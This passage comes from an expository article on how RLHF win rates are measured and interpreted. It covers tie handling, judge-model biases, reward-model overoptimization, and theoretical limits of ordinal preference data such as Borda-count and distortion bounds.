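Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that suggests how often people miss a small improvement. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Other people then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited, and chose the edited one 84.1% of the time. Some of the other votes may have been careless, but some edits may not have improved the summary.

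Ties can also lower the highest possible score. If 30% of comparisons are ties, the maximum is 0.85 when each tie counts as half a win, 0.70 when ties count as non-wins, and 1 when evaluators drop them.

Two rows of the table come from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which used GPT-4 to compare models trained with two methods, Safe-RLHF and its own HC-RLHF, against a supervised Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The percentages are consistent with a set of 83 prompts.

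| Comparison with the starting model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, majority of people | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 71.0% | 85.4% |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, majority of judge models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Safe-RLHF, GPT-4 | 54.2% | 34.9% | 10.8% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
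| HC-RLHF, GPT-4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |

Dropping ties raises HC-RLHF's win rate above 90%. In the first two rows, the trained model does better with the judge models than with people when ties count as half a win, but better with people when ties are dropped.

How ties are counted can change which model looks better. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* also compared both of its trained models with an untuned baseline. The supervised model won 51.3% of these judgments and the DPO model 45.8%. If we drop ties and "both fail" verdicts, the figures rise to 78.1% and 78.3%, respectively.

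### A judge that gives the same verdict every time

If 70% of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt, its win rate among people is 70%. A judge model that always picks the more popular answer would give it a win rate of 100%, because the judge ignores the 30% who prefer the other answer. This turns stochastic preferences into deterministic ones.

A 90% win rate from such a judge can therefore correspond to a human win rate anywhere from just over 45% to just under 95%. The rate is lowest if the model wins its 90% of comparisons by bare majorities and everyone prefers the opponent in the rest. It is highest if everyone prefers the model in the 90% it wins and the model narrowly loses the rest.

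Using the majority verdict of several judges can also raise the win rate. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, the trained model won between 56.7% and 62.0% of comparisons when the four judge models were counted individually, and 63.3% by their majority verdict.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) report a win rate above 90% over a model's supervised baseline. They used human preferences between Reddit summaries to train a preference model, which then picked the best and worst of 64 baseline responses to each new prompt. They added these pairs to the training data for a reward model, used that reward model for best-of-64 sampling, and compared the selected response with a single response from the baseline.

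The judge in this comparison was the "Autorater", a separate model that Pace and colleagues trained on held-out human preferences. Over 1,000 prompts, best-of-64 won 85.2% of comparisons when the reward model was trained only on human labels, and 90.4% when it was also trained on the extra pairs. The sampling error is about two points either way. A win rate of 90.4% is possible in theory, because a perfectly consistent judge who agreed with the reward model's ranking would give best-of-64 a win rate of 98.5%.

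However, the Autorater matched only 71.3% of human labels on pairs it had not trained on. If it also disagreed with human votes on 28.7% of pairs in the final comparison, at least 19.1% of comparisons would be wins that a human vote would reverse, because it recorded only 9.6% as losses. The human win rate would then be between 62% and 81%.

The true human win rate could be higher than that. The best of 64 responses probably differs more from a typical response than two responses in the labelled data differ from each other, which would make agreement easier. But the Autorater and the reward model both learned from the same kind of human labels, so they may share errors that inflate the result.

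GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to the supervised model even more clearly on helpfulness, with 87% wins, 1% ties and 12% losses. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 comparisons, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 92% for the win rate. Safe-RLHF won 73% of comparisons in the same test.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* is the only paper here that directly compares human and model verdicts on the same two models. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate was four percentage points higher with judge models than with human judges. With about 150 comparisons, a gap that small could be due to chance. Judge models can inflate a win rate considerably, but this experiment doesn't show that they usually do.

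### Contested pairs and the judge's own tastes

Zhang and colleagues counted how often a judge model named a winner instead of a tie on pairs that people disagreed about. They used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark.

| Human verdict on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

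On MultiPref, the judge model was just as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. Each person who votes on a contested pair also picks a winner, but people's votes split between the two responses, so the average stays near one half. A judge model's verdicts would also average about one half if they had no pattern.

Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat one that didn't by 77% to 12%. Refusals containing a flat statement that the model couldn't comply won 22% of such comparisons and lost 71%. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by changing how it refuses, even if people were evenly split about the change.

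Length affects both human and model judgments. Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote longer summaries after preference training, so they fitted a logistic regression that predicted each vote from the two models' identities and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, as if the summaries were equally long, lowered the models' win rates over the human-written summaries by about five points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model.

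A model trained on human votes can exaggerate people's preference for longer text. In the test with edited summaries, people preferred the improved version 76.2% of the time when it was shorter than the original and 88.6% when it was longer. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 66.0% of the time when it was shorter and 89.2% when it was longer.

Judge models also tend to favour the response in a particular position, and Lee and colleagues found this bias especially in smaller models. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 20% of comparisons, and otherwise gives the new model a win rate of 0.70. If the new model's response always comes first, the measured win rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70, or 0.76. If it always comes second, the measured win rate is 0.56. Randomising the order gives 0.66, which favours neither model but is still closer to one half than 0.70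 is, by the same amount as if 10% of the votes were flipped at random.

Lee and colleagues asked their labelling model about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. For some comparisons, Pace and colleagues instead counted the result as a draw if GPT-4's preference changed when the order was reversed.

The reward model used to train a policy is especially unreliable for evaluating it, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. An evaluator who relied on it could have reported a high win rate for summaries that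 people disliked.

### What to ask of a reported win rate

The first thing to check is which baseline the model was compared with and how the evaluators sampled the baseline's responses. Stiennon and colleagues always took the most probable next token, because their models performed better that way than with more random sampling. A developer who used this setting only for the new model would credit preference training with a gain that came partly from sampling.

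Readers also need the separate counts of wins, ties and losses, the number of prompts, and whether each result is a single vote or a majority verdict. Without the counts, they can't convert a win rate that excludes ties into one that includes them. For majority verdicts, they also need the individual votes, because taking a panel's majority can turn a 60% preference into a near-certain win.

For a judge model, the most useful extra figure is its agreement with individual human votes on the same comparisons. If the judge reports a win rate J and agrees with people on a share a of comparisons, the human win rate is at least

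J + a − 1.

This formula assumes that neither the judge nor the raters can call a tie. If the judge prefers the model's answers in 95% of comparisons and agrees with the raters in 95%, the model's human win rate is at least 90%. With 75% agreement, the guaranteed minimum falls to 70%. Agreement on an older benchmark can't replace this check, because the new model's answers may be longer or differ in style, and the judge may not treat those differences as people do.

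## Is a limit on win rate also a limit on quality?

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model's answer to the baseline's, but not how much they prefer it. Suppose a model copies the baseline's answers and corrects one spelling mistake in each. If every rater notices the correction, the model wins every comparison, although its users have gained almost nothing.

A model can also win most comparisons and leave people worse off on average. Suppose a change benefits 51% of users by 1 unit and harms the other 49% by 10 units. If all users vote for the answer that is better for them, the change wins 51% of comparisons, but its average effect is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10, or −4.39.

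There can therefore be a lot to gain even when the win-rate ceiling is low. Take a baseline that answers 90% of requests as well as anyone could but gives dangerous medical advice on the other 10%. If a new model fixes that advice, it ties on the 90% and wins on the rest, so the ceiling is only 0.55, yet the fix might prevent serious harm.

A model can have a win rate of one without giving the best possible answers. Two models that always beat the baseline both have a win rate of one, even if everyone prefers one of them to the other.

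In practice, the comparison stops separating good models before that point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two models that lead every baseline answer by 5 and 7 points have win rates of 99.3% and 99.9%, and an evaluator needs about 900 votes on each to tell them apart by two standard errors. Ten votes on each are enough for the same 2-point gap when the leads are 0 and 2 points, because the win rates are then 50% and 88%. Evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing the two strong models directly, since the better one would win 88% of the time.

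### Identical votes, different best models

Economists call the benefit a person gets from a response its utility. Ordinal data record which of two responses has the higher utility, while cardinal data also record the size of the difference. Preference datasets are mostly ordinal, which limits what any training method can learn from them.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, each worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 99.6.

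They prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal data. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer cares mainly about the first prompt and another mainly about the second. Both developers would label every pair of responses identically, so an algorithm would choose the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

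The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same in both cases, so the fitted reward differences are too.

The impossibility matters only if improving one answer means giving up an improvement elsewhere. A model that could give the best response to every prompt wouldn't need to know how strong people's preferences are. To show that real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they started with. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a higher DPO loss doesn't always mean a worse answer.

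### What unlimited comparisons leave out

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use a simplified model of training to study how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They treat a pre-trained model as a fixed set of circuits, each one way of answering requests. Further training only changes which circuit answers which request. The model sorts requests into a limited number of internal categories, and it can't treat two requests in the same category differently.

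In this setup, for every request and every pair of circuits, a labeller correctly reports which circuit's response has the higher utility. The developer also has unlimited computing power.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election. Each request is a voter, each circuit is a candidate, and each internal category is an electoral district that must choose one candidate or a lottery among several. Because the voters are requests rather than people, the problem arises even if all human raters agree.

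The utilities below fit a small example in the paper, in which the model can't distinguish three requests and must use the same circuit for all three. The last column counts how many other circuits each circuit beats, summed over the requests. Voting theorists call this total the Borda count.

| Circuit | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
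| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

If the training pairs include all circuits equally often, RLHF without a KL penalty picks the circuit with the highest Borda count, which is A. But C has 35% more total utility than A, even though it loses to A on two of the three requests and is not the best circuit for any of them.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. If we change each 0.9 to 0.1, every comparison has the same result, but C's total falls to 0.3 and A becomes the best choice. Always picking A gets 74% of the best possible utility with the original numbers, while always picking C gets only 15% with the new ones. Picking A about 77% of the time and C otherwise gets 80% in both cases, and no other rule can guarantee more.

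The possible loss in utility grows with the number of circuits. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pre-trained model with m circuits and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the best model has at least on the order of √m times the utility of the one the algorithm produces. This holds when there are far more possible requests than circuits or internal categories.

An example with 100 circuits shows where the square root comes from. Requests fall into ten equally large groups that the model can't tell apart, each with a different best circuit. In one group, the best circuit has a utility of 1 and the others almost 0. In the other nine groups, every circuit has a utility of about 0.01. The comparisons don't show which group is the one with the large difference, so in the worst case the algorithm uses that group's best circuit at most a tenth of the time. The average utility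 is then about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using that circuit would give 0.109, nearly six times as much.

### When the loss is small

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that they are common. In the table, a model that could tell the requests apart would use A for requests 1 and 2 and B for request 3. It would learn to do this from comparisons alone, and its total utility would be 3. The loss is also limited if there are only a few circuits to choose from.

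Zhao and colleagues suggest asking labellers to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. This works when success is close to all-or-nothing, but not when many degrees of success matter. They think a small amount of cardinal data is more promising. An earlier result in voting theory implies that a number of strength ratings proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, however many circuits there are.

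Noise in the votes can help too, but only if it depends in a known way on how strong the preference is. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, repeated votes reveal the difference in utility. In another version, a labeller chooses y over y' with probability u(y) / (u(y) + u(y')), where u is utility. Utilities of 1 and 0.5 on one request then give the same vote probabilities as 0.01 and 0.005 on another, so the votes don't show which request matters more. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow in proportion to m.

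They suspect that ordinal data particularly limit reasoning. A model that often backtracks to check its work may seldom give the neatest answer to a question, but it avoids serious mistakes over many questions, as circuit C does. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took one correct answer that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

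This result fits the theory but is limited evidence. Human labellers might judge differently, and preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. The test didn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by training on such labels.

### Distortion and differences between people

People also differ in how much they care about a response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose because of this. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability

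σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))),

where β measures how consistently users choose the response they like more. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is

highest average utility of any policy / average utility of the method's policy,

for the population where this ratio is largest, given comparisons from unlimited numbers of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the utility they could have had. If a KL limit applies, the highest average utility is that of the best policy within the limit.

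For a Nash policy, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β. DPO has the same bounds because it has the same ideal solution.

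The table gives these bounds for several values of β. The last column comes from a separate calculation with the same model.

| β | Highest possible win rate | Distortion of a Nash policy | Upper bound for RLHF | Highest win rate with no gain in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 53% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 | 74% |

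More randomness in people's choices therefore lowers the maximum win rate but raises the share of the best possible average utility that a Nash policy guarantees. At β = 1, no response can win more than 73% of comparisons, but a Nash policy guarantees at least 92% of the best possible average utility. At β = 10, where choices are less random, a response can win almost every comparison, but the guarantee falls to 20%.

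The case of β = 4.6, where users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, shows how the last column works. If 73% of users gain 0.37 in utility from a new model and the other 27% lose 1, average utility stays the same, but the new model wins 62% of comparisons. Any higher win rate would require a gain in average utility. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% over its baseline would therefore imply a gain if β were 4.6, but not necessarily if it were 10.

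### Why randomness carries information about strength

If users always choose the response they like more, someone with a slight preference votes the same way as someone with a strong one. With m responses, even the best randomised voting rules can then have a distortion on the order of √m, and the distortion of the Borda count, which RLHF follows, has no upper limit.

When choices are probabilistic, users who barely care vote almost at random, so their votes mostly cancel out. Users who care a lot pick the response they prefer nearly every time, so they have more influence on the result. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility, vote shares would show the difference in average utility exactly.

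The logistic curve is steep near zero and flattens as the utility difference grows, so votes understate strong preferences. Its slope at zero is β/4, but its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1 is only σ(β) − 1/2. D is the slope at zero divided by this average slope.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can do better with one comparison per user by constructing a population whose votes are evenly split on every pair. With β = 4.6, suppose that 2.3% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all other responses 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and the others 0.01. The minority votes for the special response 99% of the time, and the majority votes against it just over 51% of the time, so the overall vote splits 50–50. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other.

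No policy in this example can win more than half of its comparisons with any baseline. If the baseline never gives the special response, a policy that always gave it would more than double average utility. The votes don't show which response is special, so a training method could find it only by chance.

A Nash policy never does worse than the bound because it wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use straight lines to bound the logistic curve, which gives

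P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · U(y),

where U is average utility. If x is the Nash policy and y is the best policy, the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging the right-hand side shows that the best policy's utility is at most D times the Nash policy's.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee protects the average user but not every group of users. It considers whether a model with some information about its users could provide the same guarantee to several overlapping groups at once.

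### RLHF's worst case under a KL limit

A KL limit doesn't change the bound for Nash policies, but it can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues' example has three responses, a, b and c. Suppose β = 10 and 99.98% of users give them utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, respectively. The other 0.02% give b a utility of 1 and both a and c a utility of 0.

Almost all comparisons in the training data involve c, but the baseline almost never produces c and splits its output evenly between a and b. With a KL limit of log 2, the policy can shift its output freely between a and b but can't make c common. Against c, response a wins 0.022% of the time and b wins 0.025%, because a few users love b. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and moves almost all of the policy's output to it. The average utility of a is 0.1 and that of b is 0.0002, so RLHF achieves about one five-hundredth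 of the average utility it could have.

The example depends on training pairs that look nothing like the baseline's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when developers draw the pairs from the baseline, as in the standard recipe. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be unlimited at any β. These bounds may not be final. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

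### Asking people how much they care

The direct remedy is to collect cardinal data. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, who stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response in a pair with the better one. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers reported that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

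They then changed DPO so that the difference in the model's implied rewards had to match the stated amount. To test this "cardinal DPO", they asked labellers to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and checked whether each training method favoured the model the labellers chose. Cardinal DPO did so in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so plain comparisons were usually enough. In those 48, cardinal DPO favoured the labellers' choice 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

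They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the new data. The table shows how often each version output the preferred response on held-out pairs, and how often it beat a GPT-4 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs with a substantive difference | 44.8% | 47.2% |
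| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

When every pair counts equally, the methods perform almost the same. Cardinal DPO did better on pairs that labellers cared about and worse on style, which a plain win rate would not show. The gains are modest. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is about two percentage points. In a simulation, cardinal DPO achieved 50% more reward than DPO, but it received exact reward differences, which no human labeller could provide.

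### Inferring strength from repeated choices

Developers can also learn how strong people's preferences are without asking for numerical ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical results in which, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person, or choices of the best of three responses, are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate the strength of their preference.

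Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when a user compares the same two models several times on the same task. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Estimating each user's preference in the obvious way and averaging the estimates can require on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. Keeping the estimates within the possible range of utilities biases them downwards when preferences are strong, and adding more users doesn't remove the bias.

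With a correction for this bias, about log(1/Δ) repetitions are enough, and no method can use fewer in general. If Δ is 0.01, that is roughly 5 repetitions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. One version stops early for most users, so it needs only a constant number of repetitions on average.

This is more than existing data provide. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average, and a user's votes may not have concerned the same task. The theory also requires the repeated votes to be independent, but people may remember their earlier choice and repeat it.

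### The case for counting votes

Strength of preference is hard to measure. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that earlier researchers avoided cardinal feedback because they feared it would be noisy, inconsistent between labellers and tiring to give. Money is a more familiar scale than ratings from 1 to 5, but the labellers in this study never had to pay anything, and people may overstate what they would pay.

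Comparing strength between people is harder still, because five dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to adjust for differences between labellers, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Suppose the users who lose 10 in the opening example typically report differences of 10, while the others typically report differences of 1. After rescaling, each loss counts as much as each gain. The average effect rises from −4.39 to +0.02, so the rescaled data support the same change as the vote.

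Inferring strength of preference from choices has a similar problem. Gölz et al. and Aiyer and Shao both assume that β is the same for everyone. If one rater is careless and another is careful, the careful rater will appear from their votes to have stronger preferences, even if both care equally.

A win rate needs no such assumptions, which supports Zhang and Ranganath's argument that it is the only measure grounded in preference data alone. But they assume that comparisons are the only data available, and their argument doesn't show that the strength of a preference is unimportant. A developer who counts every vote equally has still chosen how to weigh a small gain for one person against a large loss for another.

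Even if we knew everyone's utilities exactly, we would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, and each would get half the votes. Someone who cares about equality could multiply the utilities instead of averaging them, and would then prefer the response that gives everyone 2, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.
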